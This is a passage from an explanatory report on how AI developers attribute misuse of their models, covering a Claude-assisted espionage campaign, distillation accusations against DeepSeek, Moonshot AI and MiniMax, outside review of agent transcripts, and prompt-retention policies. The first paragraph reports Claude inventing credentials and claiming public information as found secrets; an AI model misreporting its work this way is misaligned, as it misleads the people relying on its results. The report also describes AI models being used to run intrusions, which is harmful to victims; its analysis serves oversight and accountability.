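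Anthropic could give such an estimate because it had both the user's prompts and Claude's responses. A victim's logs might show that commands arrived faster than a person could type them, but they would not contain the instructions a person gave the model. The transcripts also showed that Claude sometimes invented credentials or claimed to have found secrets that were in fact public. A victim would have struggled to discover this from failed logins alone.

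In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Evidence Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Accounts with synchronised traffic and shared payment methods; request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
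| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure, with timing that matched the company's product plans |

Shared payment methods and synchronised traffic are good evidence that one customer controls many accounts, but they do not identify the customer. That depends on what the metadata contained. A connection from a company's own network is much harder to fake than a researcher's name on a registration form, and Anthropic did not publish enough detail to show which kind of evidence it had. Some of the traffic also came through resellers that mixed it with unrelated customers' requests, so an account could contain the work of several people. Anthropic said that other companies had, in some cases, seen the same actors on their own services. The attribution would be stronger if those companies published what they saw.

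### Whether outsiders can check

Security researchers criticised the November 2025 report because it contained no network addresses, malware fingerprints or other indicators that defenders could search for in their own logs. It also did not explain how Anthropic had connected the accounts to the Chinese state. Anthropic first wrote that the attackers had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The error made the attack appear much faster than it was, and readers had no data that would have revealed it.

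Developers have some good reasons to withhold evidence. If Anthropic explained exactly which metadata had exposed the accounts, the next group would change it. Prompts may contain a victim's passwords or another customer's private data. Swarm traces removed details of Hugging Face's internal systems from its data before release at the company's request, even though the company had already cancelled the stolen credentials. Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason. OpenAI limited Wijk and colleagues to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to protect its intellectual property, and they had to paraphrase others.

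A developer can still show the evidence to someone independent. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and stated what they had been unable to check. They agreed the questions with OpenAI, but OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information from the result. The researchers also admitted that they had considered how their report might discourage other developers from inviting reviewers. Despite these limits, the review gave outsiders a much better basis for judgment than a developer's statement of high confidence.

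Without such a review, an attribution deserves more weight when another party has separate records that match. Hugging Face's records make the July attribution strong. The distillation claims are plausible but rest mostly on Anthropic's account of its own data. For the espionage campaign, the evidence that Claude was misused is stronger than the public evidence that China was responsible, because Anthropic could observe the misuse directly but had to infer who was behind it.

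### Deleted prompts and users' privacy

Prompts are among the most revealing records a company holds, because people ask AI models about their health, marriages and employers' secrets. Developers therefore promise to delete many of them quickly. The retention periods below come from policies in force in late 2025, which companies often revise.

| Service | How long the developer keeps prompts and answers |
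|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; temporary chats for up to 30 days |
| OpenAI's programming interface | Usually up to 30 days, to monitor for abuse |
| Claude, for consumers | Up to 30 days after the user deletes the chat; up to five years if the user allows training on it |
| Anthropic's programming interface | Usually up to 30 days |
| Content that Anthropic flags as breaking its rules | Up to two years, with the safety scores kept for up to seven |
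| Google's Gemini app | 18 months unless the user changes the setting; up to three years for chats that staff review |

There are exceptions for legal duties and, in some cases, for security. Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the developer does not store prompts after processing them. The developer can still check requests automatically as they arrive, and Anthropic reserves the right to keep the results. But if a check misses an attack, nobody can go back and read the prompts.

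Suppose an intruder uses a model through an API to run an espionage campaign, and the victim discovers the campaign after 122 days, the median in Mandiant's data. If the developer deletes unflagged prompts after 30 days, it will have lost those from the first 92 days and can no longer establish what the intruder asked the model to do at the start. It may still have payment records and connection times, which are often more useful for attribution than the prompts.

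A lawsuit disrupted these arrangements in 2025. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and the newspaper and other publishers argued that deleted chats might contain evidence. On 13 May a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The order covered most ChatGPT users and ordinary API users, but not ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers or those with zero-retention contracts. OpenAI objected that the order made it break its promises to users. Its duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September, but it had to keep those it had already saved. The court later ordered it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

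The case is a strong argument against keeping every prompt for years in case an investigator needs it, because litigants can request the same records. Developers could instead keep flagged conversations for longer, as Anthropic does, and keep only the account, time, source address, model version and amount of text for the rest. That would preserve most of what helps to identify a customer. The text of any conversation the safety checks missed would still be lost after a month, so businesses with zero-retention contracts should log the requests their staff and agents make.

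These privacy arguments are much weaker for a developer's internal agents. A transcript of an ExploitGym run contains no customer's private conversation unless the agent has stolen one, so OpenAI could keep such transcripts for years with little risk to anyone's privacy.
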